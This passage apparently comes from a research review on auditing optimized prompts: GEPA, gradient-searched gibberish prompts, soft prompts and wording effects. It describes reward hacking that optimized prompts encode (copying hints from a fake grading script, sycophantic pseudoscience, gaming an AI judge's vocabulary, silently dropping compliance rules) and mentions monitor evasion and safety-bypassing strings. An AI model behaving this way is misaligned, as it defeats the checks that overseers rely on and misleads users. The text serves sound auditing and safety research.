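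- In Hinted MMLU, a sentence telling the model that it is "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the answer from the fake script more often.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum", "Surveillance" and "RFID" tended to make the model confirm users' beliefs with pseudoscience.

Neither sentence tells the model to do anything wrong. The jargon instruction probably works because it is hard to use those words in a reply to a worried user without going along with the worry. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that a careful person could notice the parts of a prompt that look weird and ask whether they might be hacks. That seems plausible for the grading script, which does not belong in an exam question. Vocabulary instructions are harder to judge this way, because operators have many ordinary reasons to include them. It would help to judge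 each sentence while the whole prompt is intact, since "Use the word Surveillance" looks suspicious next to instructions for handling believers, but less so after an editor has deleted those instructions.

Wahi reports a case from a production system in which a prompt gamed an AI judge through vocabulary alone. The judge rated the reasons that the system gave for its findings. A change to the prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting wording that the judge preferred. Precision at identifying defects, meaning the share of reported defects that were real, did not change, so $\hat{J}$ rose steeply without any improvement in the task. A reviewer could read the changed text, but one who didn't know the judge's preferences could easily have taken it for a sensible glossary. The separate measure of precision exposed the problem.

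### Hacks that never reach the prompt

An optimized prompt may not mention a bad habit that the original model already had. Biddulph and Carroll saw such a habit when they tried an early version of Word Chain, which asked the model to look at each phrase "with a ruthlessly critical eye" and explain how strong it was. Even with the starting prompt, the executor model often wrote no criticism, which was the behavior the flawed reward favored.

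The researchers solved the problem by rewording the task to ask for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid, which is harder to ignore. The executor model then criticized itself at first, and a prompt had to make it stop to gain the extra reward. The published comparison therefore covers hacks that the search introduced, not ones that were already present.

Biddulph and Carroll conclude that to measure whether a real training environment encourages hacking, developers might have to start with a model that doesn't already hack. This condition is hard to meet because models on the market have usually had a lot of reinforcement learning, possibly on environments with similar flaws. Developers could measure the hacking rate with the starting prompt before running the search, but only for hacks they have thought of.

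A prompt also may not show what the optimizer removed. In another incident that Wahi describes, corrupted labels in the evaluation data led to the removal of correct compliance rules. Suppose GEPA dropped the shop's instruction to verify identity because some practice tickets wrongly counted verification as a mistake. Every sentence in the new prompt could be accurate and harmless, and an auditor would find the change only by comparing the prompt with the previous version or by already knowing which rules should be there. "Everything the search learned" is still in the text, but sometimes only in the difference between the two prompts.

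### The gap to reinforcement learning

In two of the three environments, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Agrawal and colleagues, however, found that GEPA prompts beat a common form of reinforcement learning by 6% on average over six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer practice runs. Wahi cites other work in which simpler prompt searches or weight training did better, depending on the task, and argues that no single setting can establish a universal ranking.

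Some strategies may be inherently hard to express in natural language, which would explain what was missing from the prompts. Alternatively, a good enough prompt may exist that GEPA doesn't find. Wahi distinguishes more generally between the behaviors that some prompt could produce and those that a particular optimizer can reliably discover. GEPA makes a few large rewrites, whereas reinforcement learning takes many small steps, so it wouldn't be surprising if GEPA missed some strategies.

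Biddulph and Carroll trained a "teacher" with reinforcement learning on the same task, then showed GEPA examples of the teacher's runs. This improved GEPA's performance, even when the examples showed only what the teacher did and not its chain of thought. The method could therefore work with a teacher that reasons unintelligibly or not at all. Because better prompts were possible, some of GEPA's original shortfall against reinforcement learning came from its search and not from the limits of English. But the teacher closed only part of the gap, and nobody knows what explains the rest. The paper's abstract describes combining the performance advantages of reinforcement learning with the interpretability of prompting, which slightly overstates a partial success.

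The gap is measured in a reward that increases with hacking, so a prompt that falls short of reinforcement learning may just hack less, which would be no loss. In the Hinted MMLU calculation above, a model that copied only half of the hints would score lower than one that copied all of them but would be more accurate. The gap is a real disadvantage when the reward is mostly sound and the missing part is skill. A company would then have to choose between the better system and the more readable one. The gap would also undermine a simple test of the contrast premise, which compares prompts and weight updates with the same gain.

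How much the gap matters depends on what the prompt is for. In one of the three uses Biddulph and Carroll propose, an operator deploys the sanitized prompt in place of a trained model and accepts the lower reward. In another, which looks like the most practical of the three for now, developers use the prompt to find bugs in a training environment before training on it. They would learn from the Hinted MMLU prompt to remove accidental hints from the data, and from the Word Chain prompt to filter the model's commentary out of the grader's input. For this use, the prompt only has to describe the exploit, which it can do without matching the reward.

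The remaining use is to find out what reinforcement learning has taught a particular model, by using that model as the teacher. The gap is a serious problem here, because a prompt that reproduces most but not all of the teacher's gain could omit the strategy an auditor most needs to know about. An unwanted habit that earns little reward would be easy to lose this way.

Several replies on LessWrong discussed the part of a trained model's behavior that a prompt fails to capture. One commenter proposed measuring how large that part is, then describing it with tools that analyze a network's internal activity. The procedure would run two versions of the model, one with trained weights and one with GEPA's prompt, on the same relevant texts and average the difference in their internal activity. Developers could then analyze the difference with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks such activity down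 into many simpler components, or with an activation oracle, a model that answers questions in words about another model's internal activity. A more elaborate variant would first train a LoRA adapter to reproduce the difference between the two versions, then analyze the adapter's vectors. If the analysis found something important, developers could add a description of it to the prompt and run GEPA again.

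The same commenter saw a safety advantage in this loop. Training a model against a tool that monitors it is sometimes called "the most forbidden technique", because the model may learn to evade the tool. Here, the optimizer would use the tool's findings to write more accurate prompts and would not be rewarded for evading it. This is right as long as the findings only inform the optimizer. If developers also began to select prompts because the tool flagged nothing, they would bring back the incentive to evade it.

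Another suggestion, which needs fewer resources, was to run GEPA several times with different random seeds and compare the resulting prompts. One prompt might contain an explicit description of a hack that appears only through examples in another, so the auditor would benefit from reading both. Repeated runs can't help much with hacks that come from the executor model itself, since every run starts from the same model.

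Another commenter compared the method to imitative generalization. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* starts from the problem that people can check a model's answers only when the questions are fairly easy. A model trained on those answers may learn to predict what a human would say, even when it has the information to give a better answer. The proposal aims to narrow the gap between the information a model has and the answers people can train it to give. The commenter found imitative generalization promising but underspecified, and knew of no earlier experiments on it. GEPA with a teacher is a modest example of something similar, because it turns part of what a model has learned into instructions that people can evaluate.

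Biddulph and Carroll expect further gains from using reinforcement learning to improve the optimizer model, training the teacher to explain what it has learned, and searching over whole harnesses. The first of these could undermine the method by making prompts less legible. They never saw a completely uninterpretable prompt from GEPA, and they don't expect one unless someone specifically trains the optimizer model to write illegibly. But training the optimizer model only to raise the executor's score would not reward readable prompts. Training would favor a sentence about a logic engine over an accurate description of the hack if that sentence raised the score more.

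Long prompts also cost money because the executor model has to process them with every request. A further reply suggested that, for a sanitized prompt, the operator could either store and reuse the model's intermediate calculations or train the prompt's effects into the weights. With stored calculations, the text still determines the behavior, and the operator can recompute them after editing it. After training, the prompt only describes what the model was supposed to learn, so an auditor would have to check that the model had learned that and nothing else.

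## Unreadable prompts found by gradient-guided search

Biddulph and Carroll never got a completely uninterpretable prompt from GEPA, but several earlier prompt optimization methods regularly produced them. Those methods didn't use a language model to write the prompt. They calculated which tokens to try and chose which to keep based only on the score. The resulting prompt can contain everything the search learned in one short line of text and still violate the premise that optimized prompts are readable.

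### Choosing tokens by gradient

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) searched for prompts that make a model classify film reviews as positive or negative without fine-tuning. It used BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in blanks. The input is a review, such as "a real joy.", followed by a few trigger tokens and a blank. The program scores each verdict by adding up the probabilities the model gives to certain words in the blank, with "marvelous" counting as positive. Where a person might write "this movie was" before the blank, AutoPrompt searches for the trigger tokens that make the correct verdicts most probable.

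With five trigger positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible prompts. Even trying every way of changing a single token would take 250,000 runs of the model. Gradients offer a shortcut. The model begins by looking up an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers that represents it. Tokens can't change gradually, but the model's output does change smoothly with the numbers in the embeddings. The gradient $g_j$ records how quickly the log-probability of the correct verdict rises as each number at position $j$ increases. If a swap replaces the embedding $e_{\text{old}}$ with $e_w$, the log-probability changes by roughly

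$$(e_w - e_{\text{old}})^{\top} g_j$$

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the gradient was (2, −1) and the current token was at (0.5, 0.5). Swapping in a token at (1, 0) should then gain 1.5, one at (3, 1) should gain 4.5, and one at (0, 1) should lose 1.5. The program can calculate this estimate for the whole vocabulary after running the model forwards and backwards once. But a linear estimate is reliable only for small changes, and the token at (3, 1) is a long way from the current one. The search therefore has to try out its best candidates:

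1. It fills the trigger positions with placeholders.
2. It computes the gradient at one position on a batch of labeled reviews, and estimates the effect of every possible swap.
3. It runs the model with each of the 10 or 100 most promising tokens on a different batch.
4. It keeps the token with the best measured result and repeats the process.
5. After each round it scores the prompt on reviews it has set aside, and at the end it returns the best prompt found.

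The best prompt for RoBERTa, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for "this movie was" and 96.7% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. None of the five steps checks whether neighboring tokens make sense together, so the search can produce incoherent prompts like this one.

Some prompts do give a clue to the task. To find the position an athlete plays, AutoPrompt produced "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", which contains several sports terms. Shin and colleagues concede that the prompts lack interpretability compared with human ones, which would make some flaws hard for an auditor to detect. When the training data contained far more examples of one label than of the others, the prompts often made the most common label more likely. An English instruction to do that would be easy to spot, but no reader could tell whether "concretepathic workplace",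 a trigger AutoPrompt found for judging whether one sentence follows from another, works that way. In the experiments on factual questions, the researchers also banned proper nouns and any token that appeared as an answer in the training data, to prevent the search from storing common answers in the prompt. They had to anticipate this exploit because reading the finished prompts might not have revealed it.

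Gibberish can also come from searches that don't use the model's gradients. RLPrompt, from 2022, trains a small network by reinforcement learning to choose the prompt's tokens, guided only by the reward. It beat a range of fine-tuning and prompting methods at classifying text from a few examples and at changing a text's style. Its prompts were often ungrammatical, yet they kept much of their performance when used with other language models. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) recounts that forcing such prompts to be more like language made them less effective.

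People have also used searches of this kind to find strings that get around a model's safety training.

### Evil twins of ordinary prompts

AutoPrompt's strings solve a task, but it's hard to say what they mean, because there is no original to compare them with. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, started with an ordinary prompt $p^*$ and searched for a different prompt $p$ that has the same effect. They measured the difference in effect by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of replies $d$ under the two prompts:

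$$d_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\big]$$

It is zero only if both prompts make every reply equally probable. The first term doesn't depend on $p$, so the search can ignore it. In practice, Melamed and colleagues generated 100 replies from the original prompt and used a gradient-guided search to find the prompt that made those replies most probable. For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the same 100 replies and asked it for a prompt that could have produced them. These are two of their examples:

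| Original prompt | GPT-4's guess | KL | Result of the search | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 | Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect | 4.4 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 | Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno | 3.7 |

A divergence of 4.4 means that replies to the original prompt are typically about 80 times less probable under the garbled prompt. A divergence of 16.3 means that they are about 12 million times less probable under GPT-4's question about stars, although that question looks like a fair paraphrase.

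The garbled prompts are partly readable. Someone who read the second one would guess that the reply concerns aerating soil. It also preserves the request for two ways, which is missing from GPT-4's question, because "Két" is Hungarian for "two". An auditor could predict the model's replies much better with this string than with nothing. However, some of the English may be left over from the start of the search. Searches that began with GPT-4's guess improved on it for 92 of 100 prompts, while searches that began with arbitrary tokens roughly tied with GPT-4.

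The twins also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins optimized on the open model Vicuna to a range of other models, and had GPT-4 judge whether the responses answered the original prompts. Gemini Pro's responses got the top rating for 75 of the prompts, GPT-4's for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36. Every other model's responses got the top rating for more than half. This is a looser test than KL divergence, since a response can answer the question without resembling the replies to the original prompt. Within the Pythia family, whose models differ only in size, prompts transferred well from large models to small ones, but less well from small to large. The strings must therefore exploit something that many models have in common, so an unreadable prompt could keep working after the operator replaces the model.

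Melamed and colleagues tried two ways to make the prompts more readable. Penalizing improbable text reduced the number of strange tokens but made the prompts match the originals less well. Restricting the vocabulary to common English tokens reduced the number of odd characters without significantly changing the match.

A related experiment shows how hard such strings are to edit. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, searched for gibberish that makes a model produce one exact sentence, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article or a business email. One string that includes "thank", "uniqueNEW" and "announaching product" made Vicuna write a polite request for help announcing a unique new product. The search succeeded for 66% of the Wikipedia sentences on the smaller Vicuna model and 40% on the smaller LLaMA-2 model. But removing a single token from a working prompt cut the success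 rate to below 20%, and removing the punctuation cut it to below 3%. A prompt for a broader task would probably keep working after small edits more often, because it wouldn't have to produce an exact sentence. Still, deleting tokens from a string like this would be more likely to break the whole prompt than to remove one unwanted behavior.

### Why gibberish works

Someone might be able to translate these strings into readable English if models process them as badly distorted English, but there may be no translation if the strings work through some mechanism that has little to do with language.

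Kervadec and colleagues favor the second view. They asked two small OPT models for facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. On the larger model, AutoPrompt's "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" beat sensible phrases such as "belongs to the continent of". They also recorded which feed-forward units each prompt activated, since earlier work had linked these units to stored knowledge. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was 33 to 66 between two prompts of the same type, but only 13 to 26 between prompts of different types, such as a human one and a machine-made one. They suggest the models have accidentally developed a separate pathway for unnatural language. However, the overlap between types tended to be higher in the larger model, so the pathways might converge as models grow.

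Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, argue that the strings contain meaning that models can recover. They searched for noisy versions of ordinary sentences that two models could translate back into the originals. They then gave other models the noisy text as background, along with questions in plain English. Some of the texts described invented entities, so the models couldn't answer from memory. These are the average accuracies of five models that took no part in the search:

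| Background text | Invented entities | Simple math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Result of the search | 80% | 54% |
| Original words shuffled, with stray characters | 54% | 27% |

The gap between the last two rows matters most because it shows that the models did more than pick out familiar words. But Duan and colleagues selected strings that were easy to translate back, and their search began with the shuffled words of the original, so they showed only that some gibberish is recoverable. The string "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" came from a search with no original sentence, and it may not have a translation.

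They also fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples with noisy versions of the instructions. These models performed about as well as those trained on the ordinary instructions, with an average win rate of 49.7% in direct comparisons. This is weaker support than it seems, at least for the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, because on two sets of test questions it did better after training with random tokens or no instructions than with the ordinary ones. It may have learned mostly from the answers, which were always in plain English.

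*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* finds that optimized prompts use more tokens that are rare in the training data than natural prompts do, possibly because models have had less training on those tokens, which could give them a stronger signal during the search. It also finds that the most influential tokens in optimized prompts are mostly nouns and punctuation, which natural prompts depend on too. In one pair of prompts for a model trained on children's stories, the final period was by far the most influential token in both the original ("Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.") and its optimized counterpart, which begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles". The model's vocabulary contained only whole words, so every token in the optimized prompt is an ordinary word, which shows that restricting a search to real words doesn't make its prompts readable.

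The same paper also tested whether models process optimized prompts through a separate pathway. A simple classifier could distinguish optimized prompts from natural ones using a few of the model's internal activations. If the optimized prompts worked through those activations, switching them off should have hurt performance on optimized prompts more than on natural ones. In most layers, it hurt both about equally. A model can evidently represent the two kinds of prompt differently without processing them through separate pathways.

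*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec et al., 2024) analyzes, token by token, 208 optimized ten-token prompts that each made a Pythia model write a particular continuation. Roughly 20% of the tokens could be removed without changing the output, probably because the search has to fill a fixed number of positions. The last token was nearly impossible to replace and usually led naturally into the continuation. The remaining tokens were either fillers, which had many unrelated substitutes, or keywords, which had a few substitutes with similar meanings, such as "Tehran" and "Iran". One prompt that made the model write a critic's verdict on a film contained the word "critics" and ended with an opening quotation mark.

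The four researchers also marked by hand which tokens looked important. The tokens they chose had a median of 2 possible substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest, so their guesses were informative. However, they could see the continuation while marking the tokens, whereas an auditor has to use the prompt to predict behavior that nobody has observed yet.

The evidence about fillers also conflicts. Melamed and colleagues had expected many of the odd tokens not to matter, but replacing a token with a placeholder generally changed the model's output more for the twins than for the original prompts. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried thousands of replacements for each token and got more mixed results, with many replacements doing no harm. An auditor therefore can't safely skip the parts that look like noise. The evidence for recoverable meaning is strongest when the search imitated an existing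 text, and the case for a pathway entirely separate from ordinary language looks weak.

### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is a sequence of trained vectors that the model receives in place of word embeddings. Because the vectors don't have to match any word, gradient descent can adjust them gradually, without a search over tokens. The model's weights stay fixed, as in other kinds of prompt optimization, but the result is a file of numbers. For GPT-2 Large, which uses 1,280 numbers per token, a soft prompt of 14 vectors contains 17,920 numbers.

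The obvious way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the nearest word in the vocabulary. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that this yields gibberish, which keeps none of the soft prompt's improvement when used as a prompt. The paper compares soft prompts to a restricted form of fine-tuning rather than to clever prompting.

The decoded text can also look perfectly sensible and still be wrong. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts $p$ to solve a task while staying close to the embeddings $E(t)$ of an unrelated text $t$ of $L$ tokens. They minimized

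$$\ell(p) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert p - E(t)\rVert^2}{L}$$

where $\ell$ is the usual loss on the task and $\gamma$, usually 0.01, sets how strongly training pulls the vectors toward the text. They did this for five classification tasks and 62 texts. On four of the tasks, the decoded prompts had an average word overlap of at least 94% with the chosen text, and accuracy fell by no more than about 2% compared with unrestricted soft prompts. On the remaining task, sorting questions by type of answer, the overlap was 86%.

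One of these prompts sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, yet decoded word for word to an instruction to write down the conclusion that follows from combining two facts. Another rated film reviews and decoded to a line of C++ code that keeps a number within a given range. A prompt that correctly classifies the sentiment of a review could even decode to an instruction to reverse that sentiment. Khashabi and colleagues found that soft prompts that decoded to a description of the task were no more accurate than those that decoded to irrelevant text.

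This is possible because infinitely many vectors have the same nearest word, so a vector can move within the region around a word without changing the decoded text. The prompt enters at the first layer, so every later layer can amplify small differences in it. The relative loss of accuracy on one task fell from 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.2% with the largest, which suggests that larger models make misleading decodings easier to find.

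Khashabi and colleagues describe how a company could abuse this by selling a soft prompt for ranking résumés that disadvantages a minority group, while giving customers a harmless decoded description. Similarly, the shop's auditor might receive a text that mentions identity checks and the 100-dollar limit but omits the exception for bad reviews, which the vectors also encode. The experiment shows that decoding to the nearest words provides no protection against plausible but false descriptions. It used only GPT-2 models, and the researchers created the mismatch on purpose, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such descriptions.

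*Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) trained a model to turn soft prompts' vectors into fluent descriptions. When used as prompts, the descriptions kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance on average. They are better than gibberish, but most of the effect is missing from the text.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) turns soft prompts for a vision-language model into text by having the model write descriptions with the soft prompt active and then summarizing them. The resulting text scored 12.5 in mean average precision, ahead of GEPA's 11.6. But the same procedure without the soft prompt scored 12.2, so a high-scoring description may contain very little information about the soft prompt. More encouragingly, in a small arithmetic experiment the model could often give an exact description of a soft prompt,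 though only if the question included the context in which the researchers had trained that prompt.

### Where fluency comes from

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, explain unreadable prompts as the answer to a badly posed problem. Their task is to find a question $q$ that leads a model to a given answer $a$. A search that maximizes only $P(a \mid q)$ takes no account of whether anyone would ever write $q$. They add the probability of the question itself, and minimize

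$$-\log P(a \mid q) - \log P(q)$$

Suppose a garbled string gives the right answer with probability 0.9 and a plain question does so with probability 0.5. The garbled string scores higher under the original objective. If a language model assigns a probability of $10^{-60}$ to the string itself and $10^{-25}$ to the question, the question scores much higher under the new objective.

However, when Nando Tezoh and colleagues added the new term to the objective of a gradient-guided search that began with random tokens, the prompts were still noticeably less fluent than real questions. Their own method starts from a fluent question and repeatedly proposes a small edit, such as replacing a word with one supplied by a language model. It accepts or rejects each edit at random, with odds that favor improvements in the objective. This gave the most natural questions of all the methods they compared,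 but with slightly less confidence in the answer. Both the starting text and the source of the edits differed from the gradient-guided search, so either could account for much of the improvement. *The Safety Operator* (2026) uses similar measures to get readable text that strengthens a model's safety instructions. It rewards probable text, samples edits at random, and starts from an instruction written by a person.

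Storing an improvement as text does not by itself make it readable. The readability premise has to specify how the search proposes new prompts and whether anything keeps them fluent. In a search like GEPA, fluency comes largely from the optimizer model, whose training on human writing has made fluent text far more probable than gibberish. The search can select only from what this model writes, so it would practically never find a particular string with a probability of $10^{-60}$, however well that string might score. GEPA also asks the optimizer model to work out lessons from its examples, which encourages explanations. *Modular Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes a shift in the field from trained vectors toward language models that write and rank prompts. Models have also become much better at following plain instructions, so there is less to gain from gibberish than there was in 2020.

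Training the optimizer model for reward could weaken this protection, because it changes the probabilities that keep the prompts fluent. Developers often add a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. If the original model writes prompt $p$ with probability $\pi_0(p)$ and the prompt earns reward $R(p)$, the ideal result of training is a model that writes it with probability

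$$\pi(p) \propto \pi_0(p)\, e^{R(p)/\beta}$$

This has the same form as the objective in *BayesPrompt*, with the original model in the role of $P(q)$. A garbled prompt might be $10^{35}$ times less probable than a plain one but earn 0.05 more reward. Training would favor it only if $\beta$ were below about 0.0006. For a prompt with the same gain in reward and one odd phrase that makes it 10,000 times less probable, the threshold would be about 0.005. As the penalty weakens, strange phrases should therefore appear in otherwise readable prompts long before the prompts become complete gibberish.

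RLPrompt shows that optimizing a prompt writer for reward can produce gibberish, although its small network is very different from a modern optimizer model. *GFlowPO* (2026), whose optimizer is a language model trained on the task, suggests that optimized prompts can stay readable. It compares two optimized prompts with human-written ones, and the optimized prompts spell out rules and decision criteria that the human versions leave implicit. Two examples can't show that prompts would remain readable after longer training. A developer who trains an optimizer model could check whether its prompts are drifting toward gibberish by tracking how probable they are under the original model.

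The shop could use the same measurement, perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model, to check prompts automatically before anyone deploys them. On the larger of Kervadec and colleagues' two models, perplexity was about 30,000 for the machine-made prompts and 400 for the human ones. A check could reject prompts like these, but the shop would lose whatever extra score they earned. The check would not catch a fluent prompt that works for reasons other than its meaning.

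## Readable prompts that work in ways their text does not show

An auditor can understand every sentence of a prompt and still be wrong about what it does. Early experiments with prompts for school mathematics provide some of the best-known reasons to doubt the faithfulness premise.

### Near-synonyms and Star Trek

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) introduced OPRO, an early search in which a language model writes the prompts. At each step, the optimizer model receives the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, along with three sample problems, and writes eight new instructions. The main test was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. With different sentences placed at the start of its answer, Google's PaLM 2-L achieved these accuracies on the test problems:

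| Start of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.0% |
| "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." | 49.4% |
| "Let's work this out in a step by step way" (and so on) | 58.8% |
| "Let's solve the problem together." | 60.5% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8% |
| "Break this down." | 79.9% |
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | 80.2% |

The test set has 1,319 problems, so the sampling error is only about 1.3 points. Chance can't explain the 22-point difference in scores between two prompts that both ask the model to go step by step.

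This may be partly because this version of PaLM 2-L was not trained to follow instructions. It continued the text it was given, so the sentence worked as the opening of an answer, not as a request. "Let's work together" might lead into a different sort of text from "Let's think". But the paper also reports large differences for text-bison, which was trained to follow instructions. On puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, three instructions describing much the same procedure scored 42%, 54% and 72% during the search. That comparison used at most 50 puzzles, and the best instruction explains the elimination step more clearly than the other two.

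In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) tried 60 combinations of phrases such as "This will be fun!" on three open models, then had each model optimize its own prompt. Llama2-70B's best prompt from a search with 50 problems included the instruction to "plot a course through this turbulence and locate the source of the anomaly", and the answer had to begin as a captain's log entry. They concluded that an affinity for Star Trek can improve the model's mathematics.

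The reported results give this little support. With the Star Trek prompt, the model solved 33 of the 50 problems used in the search but only 26 of 50 others. It solved 30 of those others with no system prompt. With the best encouraging prompt, which Battle and Gollapudi picked using those other problems, it solved 34 of them but only 22 of the search problems. Each prompt did better on the problems used to select it. Battle and Gollapudi also didn't test the Star Trek prompt without its Star Trek framing.

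An odd sentence in an optimized prompt may do nothing useful. In *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), the prompt search on a Llama 2 model selected "The correlation is present", which scored 28%, while "Let's think step by step" scored 39%.

### Deleting and rewording

An auditor can find out whether a sentence matters by deleting it, and whether its exact wording matters by rewording it. Let $S(p)$ be the average score with prompt $p$. The ablation effect of a sentence $s$ is the score with it minus the score without it:

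$$A(s) = S(p) - S(p \text{ without } s)$$

The paraphrase gap is the score of the prompt minus the mean score of $n$ rewordings $p'_1, \dots, p'_n$ with the same meaning:

$$G(p) = S(p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(p'_i)$$

A large gap shows that the wording, and not only the meaning, carries the effect. Suppose the shop's prompt scores 0.90, and the auditor tests two of its sentences, trying five rewordings of each:

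| Sentence | Score without it | Ablation effect | Mean score when reworded | Paraphrase gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You may pay refunds of up to 100 dollars yourself." | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| "Every customer is a guest in our house." | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.07 |

The sentence about refunds has a large effect, and any clear statement of the rule would work as well. The sentence about guests also helps, but it loses nearly all of its benefit when the auditor rewords it as "Treat customers as you would treat visitors". The auditor can therefore understand the sentence and still have little idea why it works.

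The OPRO results allow a rough calculation of the same kind. The ablation effect of "Let's think step by step" was 37.8 points (71.8 − 34.0). The two longer step-by-step sentences averaged 54.1. If they count as rewordings, the paraphrase gap is 17.7 points, almost half of the ablation effect.

Both tests need many tickets. With pass-or-fail grades on 100 tickets, each score has a standard error of three to four points, so a seven-point gap could be chance. With 1,000 tickets, the standard error is about one point. The auditor also has to use new tickets, because the search has already picked the prompt that did best on the old ones. If the scores of ten rewordings vary with a standard deviation of two points, the best will be about three points above their mean on average, even if all ten mean the same thing.

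Much of what prompt optimizers achieve may come from trying many prompts and keeping the one that scores best. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, tested a simple control that has a model write prompts from random examples and keeps the best scorer, without using any information about errors. On six tasks with GPT-4.1-mini, it matched GEPA's average accuracy of about 61% with 55% fewer runs, though GEPA was six points better on questions that needed several searches. Each method was tested only once. The result suggests that an edit may raise the score for reasons other than the optimizer model's reasons for making it. A GEPA prompt can read like a list of lessons from past failures even when part of its advantage comes from wording that happened to score well.

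Repetition can make the ablation test misleading. If two sentences both tell the assistant to pay off angry customers, deleting either one may change nothing, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that neither matters. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) found that 34% of the text in prompts from the optimizer MIPROv2 was repetitive. Prompts from another optimizer, TextGrad, grew to 14.7 times their original length on average. In one example, TextGrad's prompt had 4,002 characters, while a 302-character prompt for the same task also passed every test. For prompts like these, the auditor has to delete related sentences together.

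*PrefPO* also describes prompts that accurately describe the behavior but misrepresent the task. In one case, the user asked for at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad changed this to exactly 65, presumably to stay above the minimum. A reader could predict the output's length from the new prompt but would not learn what the user had asked for. An AI judge flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts for gaming the criteria in ways like this, compared with 37% for the optimizer that Singhal and colleagues propose. The judge also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, so the difference between the optimizers is more informative than either rate alone.

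### Wording effects in newer models

Newer models seem less sensitive to wording than the early results suggest, at least on average. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 differently worded templates. Under a common scoring method, which compares the probabilities of the answer options, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a science exam ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged whether each written answer was correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The first method had marked many correct answers wrong because they weren't in the expected form. A paraphrase test therefore needs a grader that recognizes the right behavior however the executor model expresses it.

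Individual answers can change even when the average score is stable. Hua and colleagues had people grade a sample of answers, and for 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. The figure was 32% for GPT-4.1-mini on mathematics problems. A shop that cares about what happens to customers who make threats should therefore measure how often 240-dollar payouts occur under each rewording, as well as the overall score.

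*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) is a good example of how to run the test. In its questions, an AI system chooses whether to attend first to a living being or to an object. One model rewrote 285 of the questions, with instructions to keep every number, hazard and option. Two other models separately checked each rewrite for equal meaning, unchanged constraints, natural English and a real change in wording. The researchers dropped any rewrite that either checker rejected, which left 262. Across four models, they found no statistically reliable shift in the choices.

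Smaller effects of wording remain, and they are hard to predict. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that, across 120 tasks and five models, adjusting particular features of the wording, such as word forms, can bring significant gains. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that politeness sometimes helps a model answer a question and sometimes hurts. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two small models lost 6 to 10 points when researchers reworded exam questions. This is weaker evidence about prompts because the instructions were not reworded.

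A recent model can also disregard a sentence that is still in its prompt. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) used GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad to optimize prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5. The starting prompt for answering questions about a text included the requirement "Respond with a single JSON object and nothing else", but the optimizers' score depended only on whether the answers were correct. In 61 of 63 cases, the key phrase of a requirement was still in the prompt after optimization. Yet on questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, the model wrote out its reasoning before the JSON object in 26% to 62% of its answers, depending on the optimizer, compared with 3% with the starting prompt.

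As a result, with a limit of 200 tokens per response, between 14% and 47% of responses to the optimized prompts broke off before the answer appeared. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, these failures vanished, and accuracy was between 55% and 64%, compared with 19% for the starting prompt. Han and Kim searched only for key phrases, so other sentences in the optimized prompts may have asked for reasoning. A careful reader might notice that such a request conflicts with "nothing else", but would still have to guess which instruction the model would follow. An auditor who took "nothing else" literally would also have been wrong about the starting prompt, because most answers to it put formatting marks around the JSON object.

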